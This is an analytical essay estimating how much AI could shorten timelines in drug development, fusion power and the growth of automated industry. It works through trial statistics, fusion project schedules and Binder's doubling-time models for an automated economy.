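The number of drugs approved each year can change much more. Suppose 100 candidates enter Phase I every year. The table shows how many drugs are eventually approved each year if discovery gets faster, if the Phase II success rate then doubles from 34% to 68%, and if companies also test ten times as many candidates.

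| | Years from start to approval | Phase III trials started each year | Drugs approved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.5 | 18 | 12 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 9.45 | 18 | 12 |
| Phase II success also doubles | 9.45 | 37 | 23 |
| Ten times as many candidates too | 9.45 | 367 | 234 |

Approvals rise twentyfold in the last row, but the industry has to run twenty times as many Phase III trials.

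Paul and colleagues' cost estimates also suggest that success rates matter more than the speed of discovery. They put the average direct cost of an approved drug at $873 million, including failures. Only a quarter of that goes on the first three stages. Making those stages ten times cheaper would give 29% more drugs for the same money. Doubling the success rate in Phase II would give 52% more, and doing both would give 83% more.

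These delays matter a great deal for a claim about one decade. Suppose powerful AI immediately makes companies start ten times as many equally good projects, and each takes *L* years to reach approval. Approvals continue at the old rate for *L* years and then rise tenfold. The first ten years bring

L + 10 × (10 − L) = 100 − 9L

baseline years' worth of new drugs. At 9.45 years per drug, that is only 15. If each drug takes one year, it is 91. To get 50 baseline years' worth of drugs in the decade, companies would have to bring each one from start to approval in about five and a half years.

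Our knowledge of biology could still grow much more than the number of treatments. If Amodei is right about the rate of major discoveries, researchers might understand a disease within a few years, but patients might wait most of another decade for the drug. He also expects the treatments to arrive within the decade, which would require much shorter trials. He suggests about a year from start to finish for drugs that work very well.

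### What AI has sped up so far

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, reported in 2025 that researchers using AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Some of the difference may not be due to AlphaFold, because the laboratories that adopted it may have been growing anyway. It is too early for AlphaFold to have affected drug approvals. DeepMind released the system in 2021, so a typical drug project that began then with one of its predictions would reach patients around 2034.

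General-purpose AI systems can now also design proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two versions of Claude, with little human help, designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen molecule. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, but a good binder can still be toxic or fail to help patients, so this mostly shortens the early stages of drug development.

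The best evidence about the whole process comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, roughly three times as fast as the average in the table above.

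Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on a Phase II trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is promising, but only 18 patients received that dose. In the planned Phase III trial, 320 patients at 47 hospitals and clinics in China will take the drug or a placebo for a year.

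The trials are taking about as long as usual. Insilico began Phase I in early 2022 and gave the first Phase III patient a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That would put approval in 2029 or 2030, about eight years after Phase I began. Paul and colleagues' averages for the same stages also add up to eight years.

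AI might still help by producing drugs that fail less often. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II, about the average. With only ten drugs, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The drugs were also not a random sample. Companies may have started with targets that researchers already understood well.

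### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new family of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how the agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of the enzymes.

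The search took 950 agents 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. The agents finished sooner, but their combined time was about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time human work, so they didn't necessarily do less work.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. He suspects this information reached the model in training, or that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they suggested. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. The Irish Times reports that messages and other documents seem to confirm that Mestre used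 Claude extensively in this research, but they don't establish how Claude found the enzymes.

Even if Claude found the enzymes independently, the discovery is weak evidence about the multiplier, because Mestre had already come across them in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude. At most, the announcement let other scientists read about them sooner.

Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do in the virus or whether they could edit genes. Finding out will take laboratory experiments. Yuval Elani, a biotechnologist at Imperial College London, told Scripps News that robots are not close to doing the delicate, one-off work involved. Anthropic is developing ways for its agents to operate laboratory equipment.

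### Predicting which drugs will work

Most drugs that enter Phase II have already looked promising in cells and animals, yet two thirds of them fail. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley argue that poor disease models are a major reason. They calculate that a small improvement in how well a model predicts results in people can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

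Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate drugs and picks the one with the best score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well the drugs work in patients, the chosen drug will on average work 1.6 standard deviations better in patients than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates raises this to 1.9. But the laboratory could get the same improvement with the original 1,000 if it raised the correlation to 0.6. So an AI system that only helps companies run more molecules through the same mouse tests may not help patients much.

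Amodei replies that AI would also develop better animal and cell models, and perhaps simulations accurate enough to replace some trials. These would directly address the main cause of failure. However, it is hard to know when to trust new models. Researchers can check them against past trials, but a model that predicts the effects of old kinds of drugs well may be wrong about a new kind, and only a trial in people can reveal the mistake.

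Progress also depends on the quality of the data. Anthropic notes that an agent can make a whole analysis worthless by looking up a gene's position in the wrong version of a genome. AI could help clean up old records, but it can't recover measurements that nobody took.

### Making trials shorter

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. If a drug's effect is *d* standard deviations, each of the two groups in a simple trial needs about

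n = 16 / d²

patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A weak effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients in each group, while a strong one of 0.8 requires only 25. If doctors recruit 20 patients a month, recruitment falls from 40 months to two and a half. Better drugs could therefore ease the shortage of patients, which would otherwise get much worse if companies tested ten times as many candidates.

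Some parts of a trial don't shrink in this way. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the drug might cause harm after a year of use, patients have to take it for a year to find out. Regulators could approve a drug sooner and study these risks in ordinary patients afterwards, but that exposes more people to any harm.

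The COVID-19 vaccines are Amodei's main example of how fast trials can go. By his count, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks approval should have taken only about two. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and production took up almost all the time until the vaccine's authorisation in December, and AI could not have shortened those stages just by designing the vaccine faster.

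Those trials were unusually quick because companies overlapped the phases, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and the vaccines worked extremely well. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 162 of the first 170 people to fall ill had received the placebo. The virus was also spreading so fast that enough people caught it within months, which wouldn't happen with a disease that develops over ten years. A two-month approval would also have needed looser rules, because American regulators wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose.

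Companies could overlap phases for other drugs, but doing so is expensive when most drugs fail. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 54 normally reach Phase II and 18 reach Phase III. Running the last two phases at the same time could save up to two and a half years, but it would mean 54 Phase III trials instead of 18. If AI doubled the success rate in Phase II, 37 drugs would need a Phase III trial anyway, so the extra cost of overlapping would be much smaller. Better predictions could therefore speed up trials and raise the number that succeed.

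Faster official reviews would help less. If regulators approved every successful drug immediately and companies launched it the same day, the 9.45 years in the example would fall to 7.95. But regulators also influence how long trials take, through the evidence and permissions they require. Amodei considers much of this bureaucracy unnecessary, though he points out that approved medicines generally reach patients more reliably than many other technologies reach their users.

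### Ageing

Amodei thinks a century of progress compressed into 5 to 10 years might double the human lifespan. He is extrapolating from the 20th century, when life expectancy almost doubled. The comparison is weak, because much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and from infectious diseases, and little from slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but expects the trend to continue.

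Testing a drug against ageing is hard because its effect builds up slowly. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, so that the risk doubled every sixteen years instead, a person's risk after one year of treatment would be only 4% lower than without the drug. It would be 20% lower after five years and 35% lower after ten.

A larger trial can make up for some of this delay. Detecting a 20% difference in death rates requires observing roughly 670 deaths, and detecting a 4% difference requires about 25 times as many, or nearly 17,000. If 1.5% of participants die each year, the trial would need more than a million people to find a 4% difference within a year. Watching someone live to 150 would still take at least several decades, however many people took part. Amodei accepts in a footnote that scientists might double the human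 lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and not know it yet.

Researchers could instead use surrogate measures, which change sooner than the outcome that matters. "Ageing clocks", for example, estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body. Insilico Medicine reports that patients who took rentosertib had lower biological ages on six clocks. But a clock that predicts who will die sooner may not show whether a drug helps people live longer.

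Surrogates have been reliable in some areas of medicine and misleading in others. Measuring the amount of virus in the blood greatly shortened trials of HIV drugs. But in the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. To learn whether an ageing clock is a reliable surrogate, researchers need at least some trials that last long enough to count deaths. AI could help them find better clocks, and starting the long trials early would reduce the delay later.

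### Critics who expect more than a century

Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. Commenters on the forum LessWrong object that he imagines AI systems only somewhat smarter than the best people, when they could soon become far smarter and more numerous. One commenter expects that, if AI beats top experts in 2027 and people go as fast as they can, energy production could be more than ten billion times higher by 2035. That much energy could run far more computers, which could make it practical to run simulations that were previously impossible.

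Another commenter expects that nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) will remove the limits on experiments, or that robots will make experiments at least ten times faster. Robots could help in laboratories where work is delayed until someone is free to handle cells and samples. But they wouldn't change how fast a patient's lungs scar, so a trial like rentosertib's would still require a year of treatment.

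Amodei anticipated part of this criticism. He expects AI to improve further but thinks slow experiments and other limits will make further gains in intelligence matter less and less. He also suggests that society could not absorb change much faster than he describes without extreme turbulence. The risk of turbulence is a reason for people to choose a slower pace, and the critics ask why he doesn't say more clearly whether his forecast assumes they will.

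The critics are right that nobody has shown these delays to be unavoidable. An accurate simulation of the human body would let researchers try a drug on thousands of virtual patients in a day, and the estimate of one year per drug would then be too long. But to build one, researchers would need both much more computing power and an understanding of how the body's cells and organs interact. Much of that understanding still has to come from experiments on living tissue.

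## Fusion power: which parts of the timeline AI could shorten

A fusion project usually builds one large machine, runs it for years and then builds the next, whereas a drug company can test thousands of molecules at once. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees, and at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most large projects hold the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets.

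People who ask when fusion will arrive may mean any of four goals:

- *Scientific gain*: the fusion reactions release more energy than the heating system delivers to the fuel. The ratio of the two is Q, so the goal is a Q above 1.
- *Net electricity*: the whole machine generates more electricity than it uses.
- *A commercial plant*: the plant runs reliably and sells electricity at a price that covers its costs.
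- *A meaningful share of supply*: enough plants to provide, say, 10% of the world's electricity.

Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has reached scientific gain. In December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule, which released 3.15 megajoules. By April 2025 the laboratory had raised the yield to 8.6 megajoules, a Q of about 4. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so NIF is far from producing net electricity.

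The same gap exists for tokamaks. ITER, an international project in southern France, aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. ITER is an experiment and will have no turbine, but one that converted 40% of the fusion power into electricity would supply only 200 megawatts.

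### Where the projects stand in late 2026

In November 2026, ITER's builders lowered the seventh of nine modules of the machine's core into place. This was about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Under that schedule, research begins in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments begin in 2039.

The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. CFS's chief science officer said in September 2026 that SPARC was nearly complete and would start up in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). It will begin with low-power plasmas and work up to a Q above 1. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) describes this as comfortably within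 reach. Shankland works for CFS, but the design target is a Q above 10, which leaves some margin. CFS expects to connect its first power plant, ARC, to the grid in the early 2030s.

Helion, another American company, has promised electricity sooner than anyone else. It is building a plant called Orion to supply Microsoft, but now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028". Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, quotes an executive who ruled out full operation at 50 megawatts that year. Helion has also changed the goal for its prototype, Polaris, from producing net electricity to producing some electricity from fusion. Two physicists argued in papers this year that the approach may not work, because the fuel would lose energy too fast. Helion replies that it can recover the energy before the fuel cools. If the critics are right, Helion would need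 a different design, so faster construction won't help.

The US Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2025) plans public research facilities to help private companies expand in the 2030s, but it does not commit the government to a specific level of funding. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says nobody will connect a fusion plant to the grid within five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*. The European research consortium EUROfusion expects commercial plants based on ITER no earlier than the 2060s, according to TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028*.

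### How past forecasts turned out

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. A 1976 US government plan gave schedules for five levels of spending. The highest would have produced a demonstration plant in about 1990, while the lowest would never have produced one. Spending later fell below even the lowest level, so the lack of a plant doesn't show that the engineers misjudged the physics. Estimates of how soon fusion would arrive without AI therefore depend partly on forecasts of budgets.

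Fusion projects have also missed or softened recent targets, although money has been easier to find:

| Goal | Earlier target | Target in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ITER begins operating | 2018, then 2025 | 2034 |
| ITER uses deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |
| SPARC shows scientific gain | 2025 | after start-up in 2027 |
| Polaris produces net electricity | 2024 | goal replaced |
| Orion starts producing electricity | 2028 | "initial operations" in 2028, with full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

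ITER's planned start was no closer in 2024 than when construction began in 2010. The schedule put first plasma eight years away in 2010 and nine years away in 2016. In 2024, it put the start of operation ten years away. The comparison is slightly unfair because the current plan starts with a more complete machine.

One cause was a manufacturing fault. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that leak tests in late 2021 revealed cracks in the cooling pipes of ITER's thermal shield. Chlorine residue from silver-plating had corroded metal already under stress from bending and welding. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a module it had already installed. Better plasma simulations could not have prevented this, but an AI system that checked the manufacturing process might have, if the factory had collected the right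 data.

### What AI has done for plasma physics

The best-known work on AI and fusion concerns control. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then used it to run TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne with 19 magnetic control coils. The network took in 92 measurements and set the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. It replaced the several controllers that engineers normally design for the plasma's position, current and shape. It held the plasma in a range of shapes and kept two plasmas in the chamber at once.

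This makes it easier to try a new plasma shape, since engineers can specify the shape and have the network compute how to produce it. However, each experiment on TCV lasts only a few seconds, and the machine is not designed to produce fusion power.

Other researchers use AI to avoid instabilities. A disruption is a sudden loss of control of the plasma in a tokamak, and it can damage a large machine. Julian Kates-Harbeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that a neural network trained on data from DIII-D, an American tokamak, could also predict disruptions at JET, a larger one in Britain. This matters for ITER and SPARC, whose operators can't wait for thousands of disruptions before learning to prevent them. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used AI on DIII-D to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape before an instability called a tearing mode could form. Such systems could prevent months of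 repairs, though this gain is easy to overlook because the accidents never happen.

AI also speeds up simulation. Researchers can run a slow model of plasma turbulence many times, train a network to imitate the results, and then use the network instead. One team trained such a network on about 300 million calculations. It produces results in a fraction of a second, so researchers can simulate many more ways of running a machine. But such a network also reproduces the original model's errors about real plasma.

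Google DeepMind and CFS announced in October 2025 that they would use these methods on SPARC. CFS plans experiments with TORAX, a fast simulator from DeepMind, and the two companies are looking for settings that produce the most fusion power without overheating the walls. SPARC was already well into construction when the collaboration began, so the work can do little to speed up building, but it could shorten the period between first plasma and scientific gain. JET took 14 years to go from its first plasma in 1983 to its best Q, about 0.67, in 1997.

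Some companies also credit AI with design choices. Hephaestus, a fusion company founded in London, says an AI search of tokamak designs picked out negative triangularity, a plasma shape that reverses the usual D. The company presents this shape as a cheaper route to fusion. But Hephaestus's co-founder Antoine Pochelon had helped produce much of the original experimental evidence for the shape, so the search mainly drew attention to an idea physicists already had.

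These results have not moved any of the announced dates earlier. ITER attributes the faster assembly of its core to the experience its crews gained from one module to the next. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that the agency managing Europe's share of ITER used AI to cross-check data from factories, but gives no figure for the time saved.

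### Design and construction

Plasma theory and design depend mostly on thinking and computing, so AI could speed them up most. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in June that it had published the physics of its ARC power plant in five peer-reviewed papers, although SPARC has not yet produced any plasma. SPARC's results may force changes to the design, which AI could make in weeks instead of years, but only once those results are available.

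Construction takes longer than its labour alone would suggest. The five European sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel required more than 2 million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. A team of 300 could work 2 million hours in about four years, yet the sectors took 16. All five reached the site within the last two of those years, which suggests that much of the time was spent learning how to make them, though the factories also worked on several at once. AI might shorten that learning even without doing any of the welding.

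Robots could help with the physical work. Twelve of them will weld ITER's nine sectors together (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). The hard part is joining the steel without warping the ring, so doubling the number of robots would not necessarily halve the time.

### Neutrons, tritium and operating time

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fast neutron carries away 80% of the energy. These neutrons knock atoms in the surrounding steel out of place and produce helium in it, which makes the steel brittle. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of place. European designers want the steel in their demonstration plant to survive about 20 displacements per atom at first and 50 later.

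The strength of the neutron source determines how long a test takes. If a test facility causes 15 displacements per atom a year, testing steel to 50 displacements per atom takes more than three years, however fast researchers analyse the samples. Ordinary nuclear reactors supply plenty of neutrons, but these have less energy than fusion neutrons and produce much less helium in most steels. Spain and its partners are therefore building a dedicated source near Granada, which will test only small samples. AI can choose better alloys to test there, which could save several rounds of testing.

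A plant could also open before anyone has a material that lasts for decades, if its operators can replace the damaged parts. Early designs of ARC, for example, include a replaceable inner vessel. But the plant would have to shut down more often, and its electricity would cost more.

Tritium supply is another constraint because tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous running, but the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. The plant must therefore make its own, using a blanket around the plasma that contains lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons escape or get absorbed elsewhere, so designers add materials that multiply the neutrons. Simulations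 can estimate how much tritium a blanket would make, but nobody has yet run a complete one in a fusion plant.

Operators also need time to find out what fails. In February 2025, the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes without using tritium, but a power plant has to run for months. AI could diagnose each fault faster and choose more informative experiments, but slow wear may still take years to appear.

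### Licensing

In the United States, licensing may take less time than people expect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission classes fusion machines with particle accelerators rather than nuclear reactors, and Congress confirmed this in 2024. Paleja (2026), in *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*, reports that Helion obtained its two radiation licences from Washington state's health department, clearing the way for the generator building. Helion had not published a peer-reviewed paper showing that its machine works. The licences concern radiation safety, so they are little evidence of whether Helion's Orion plant will produce electricity.

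AI can prepare an application quickly, but regulators decide how long to examine it and when to hold public hearings. A plant with much more tritium on site than Orion might also face a longer review. The state's review of Orion is therefore weak evidence about licensing elsewhere.

### An illustration with 25 baseline years

Suppose a first commercial plant is 25 baseline years away, with 6 years for design, 9 for construction, 6 for testing and 4 for licensing. These numbers are invented to show how the parts combine. If AI makes design 10 times faster, construction and testing 1.5 times faster, and licensing no faster, the plant takes

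6/10 + 9/1.5 + 6/1.5 + 4/1 = 14.6 years

and the multiplier is 25/14.6, or 1.7. Even instant design would save only another 0.6 years.

Robotic construction would help more. If robots and standard parts made building three times as fast instead of 1.5 times, the total would fall to 11.6 years. A design good enough to skip a prototype would also shorten the timeline. If the prototype accounts for 4 of the 9 years of construction and 3 of the 6 years of testing, skipping it would cut the total to 9.9 years, even with building only 1.5 times as fast.

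| Case | Design | Construction | Testing | Licensing | Total years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| AI, with the speed-ups above | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| Robotic construction | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| No prototype | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2 | 4 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Robotic construction and no prototype | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2 | 4 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

Skipping the prototype saves 4.7 years if the design works. If the design fails, starting again takes another 9.9 years. Assuming a prototype would have caught the fault without causing further delay, skipping it saves time on average only if the chance of failure is below about 47%. A company might still build the prototype even if the chance of failure were only 20%, because a failed commercial plant would probably cost much more than a failed prototype.

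The multiplier also depends on when AI starts to help. If these speed-ups begin five years into the project, people will already have done five of the six years of design, so the plant takes 19.1 years and the multiplier is only 1.3. SPARC is in this position today, because AI arrived after most of its design work.

Overlapping the stages can save time with or without AI. If the regulator reviews the plant during construction, the four years of licensing add nothing to the total, which falls from 14.6 years to 10.6. The baseline without AI should also fall, from 25 years to 21, so the multiplier rises only to about 2.

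Projects may also have to wait for parts that better research could improve. Helion's chief executive says that halving the losses in its power electronics could double a fusion system's output. According to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*, he expects a new research programme to produce results too late for the Orion plant but in time for later ones. A company that expects AI to produce much better designs soon would face a similar choice between building now and waiting.

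### From one plant to a tenth of the world's electricity

New energy sources have usually taken decades to spread. Robert Gross and colleagues found in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018) that technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use. Vaclav Smil's history of world energy shows that even established fuels spread slowly. Coal rose from 5% of supply in about 1840 to 50% in about 1900, and natural gas took about 55 years to go from 5% to 25%.

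In *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009), Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh wrote that a new energy source typically grows about tenfold per decade until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy, and then adds a roughly constant amount each year. They attributed the slowdown partly to the long life of existing plants, which owners are reluctant to close early.

If fusion follows this pattern, it would take about 55 years to go from one plant to 10% of the world's present electricity. CFS expects ARC to supply about 400 megawatts, so about 100 such plants would provide 1%. At tenfold growth per decade, going from one plant to 100 would take 20 years. Builders would then be adding about 26 plants a year, and at that constant rate they would need another 35 years to reach 1,000 plants, or 10%.

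In this illustration, fusion therefore reaches 10% of supply after 25 + 55 = 80 years without AI. If AI brings forward only the first plant, this takes 69.6 years, so the multiplier is 1.15 for this goal, compared with 1.7 for the first plant.

Solar power broke this pattern, growing from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024 without settling into constant yearly additions. But factories make solar panels by the million and installers can put them up within weeks, while every fusion plant needs large magnets, a vacuum vessel and a supply of tritium. The magnets alone would require a much larger industry. CFS's September 2026 order for magnet tape was the largest of its kind, yet it was for only about twice as much as SPARC contains. A hundred ARC plants would need about 50 such orders, even if each used no more tape than SPARC.

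If AI and robots removed those manufacturing limits and the number of plants could double every year, growing from one plant to 1,000 would take ten years. The supply of tritium could then limit growth. Suppose each plant burns 56 kilograms of tritium a year, makes 5% more than it burns, and needs 5 kilograms to start. After losses to decay, a plant would take about two years to produce enough for one more. The number of plants could then double only every two years, and reaching 1,000 would take about 20 years. If each plant made only 2% more than it burned, the doubling time would be about six years.

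AI could also loosen this limit by designing fuel systems that need less tritium. Halving the starting stock to 2.5 kilograms would cut the doubling time at 5% to about a year. Fusion would then reach 10% of supply about 25 years from now, and most of the gain over the 80 years would come from building plants faster.

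## Physical industry: how fast factories and power supply could double

An invention starts to matter when enough copies exist, and building them can take much longer than designing the first one. In the fusion example, doubling the number of plants faster saved much more time than finishing the first one sooner.

Forecasters can estimate such doubling times without predicting any research by holding designs fixed and asking how long existing factories, mines and power plants would take to build a second set of themselves. The result measures growth in output, not a speed-up multiplier. At today's growth of about 3% a year, world output doubles every 23 years.

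### Growth when labour is free

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. His main tables cover 398 industries in 2017. He adds data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He then assumes that robots and AI do all the work at no cost, and computes the fastest growth these industries could sustain if they reinvested everything they made.

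A simple example of the method is an economy that makes only machines and steel. Each year it uses $50 of steel to make $100 of machines. The machine factories contain $80 of machines and the steel mills contain $60, so the stock is worth $140. A tenth of the stock wears out each year, and replacing it takes $14 of the new machines. There are no workers to feed, so the other $86 can go into new factories and mills. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 86/140, or 0.61 a year. If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in 1.1 years.

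For many industries, the same calculation becomes

x = A x + D x + g B x

where *x* lists the yearly output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it must have in place. Solving the equation gives both the fastest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

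The figures in the example are invented to give the same 0.61 a year that Binder finds for American industry with free labour. Real economies grow far more slowly because they consume most of what they make. If households in the example took $72 of the machines as cars and appliances, only $14 would be left for expansion, and the stock would grow by 10% a year.

Robots and computing do cost money. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working almost without a break, the robot would replace about $260,000 of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The table shows how this and other costs lengthen the doubling time. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

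| Doubling time in years | Today's working hours | Round the clock, normal downtime | Round the clock, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fuel become costlier | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume roughly half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Similar tables for 16 rich countries give 1.0 to 1.8 years with free labour, so the result isn't specific to American industry.

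However, it is more sensitive to costs than the table suggests. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the 0.9 years in the middle column becomes 1.5. In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems inconsistent with his own figures. Switching the economy to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, also increases the 0.9 years to 1.5.

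### Starting from today's factories

An economy growing this fast would consist mostly of heavy industry. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today and would have to make up about 17%. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest route from today's economy to that one without letting consumption fall below its present level.

Machinery output doubles within months, but utilities, mainly electricity, are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. Utility output takes 2.4 years to double even if factories run round the clock and new buildings are ready at once. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. So even on Binder's assumptions, growth in the first few years after full automation would be much slower than a yearly doubling.

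Industry could then grow faster by changing its methods, without any new technology. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and fewer machines per ton of steel than a modern one, which becomes an advantage when robots make labour cheap. Factories without people also need no offices or canteens, and machines don't have to last 30 years if the economy will soon be many times larger. Binder estimates that changes like these would bring the doubling time to four to eight months.

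### Energy payback time

The energy needed to build a power supply ultimately limits how fast it can grow. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it. If the payback time is 200 days, the number of panels can grow by at most 1/200 a day, even if all their energy goes into making more panels, so doubling takes at least 139 days.

Large solar plants today take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them, mainly because their panels have to survive outdoors for decades. An economy that doubles every few weeks could manage with panels that last one year. Binder therefore designed a minimal system in the fourth part of his series. Its panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples.

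With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system repays its energy in about ten days, which would allow it to double in seven. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for the time it takes to build them raises it to 16. The design assumes several engineering advances:

- Manufacturers can mass-produce cells with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, that convert 25% of sunlight and last a year outdoors. The best laboratory cells of this type reach 28%, but nobody makes them on a large scale.
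- Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, work for a year with a cheap catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.
- Engineers can build light, short-lived versions of the plants for all 36 manufacturing processes. Binder used Claude to estimate what these plants would weigh.
- Robots are plentiful, and materials move between factories with little delay.

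The 16-day figure is a limit set by energy alone. In Binder's tables for an economy using today's energy sources, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about 7 months to 5.5 months, because steel and machine tools hold growth back. To double everything in weeks, engineers would have to redesign those industries as drastically as the solar panel. Robots and chips may be harder still because they need long supply chains, and Binder has not estimated how fast redesigned versions of them could grow.

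### People, robots and very small machines

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI plans the work and guides human workers through it, so a novice can do much of what an expert does. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If it took five years, output would double every 18 months.

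The estimate looks most optimistic at this stage. If twice as many people worked in factories, in two shifts on the same machines, each hour of machine time would still have to yield five times as much for output to rise tenfold, unless factories added machines. In Binder's model, electricity supply takes 4.9 years to grow eightfold, even with robots doing all the work and no construction delays. A tenfold rise is easier to believe for goods that need little power and come from factories that now stand idle much of the time.

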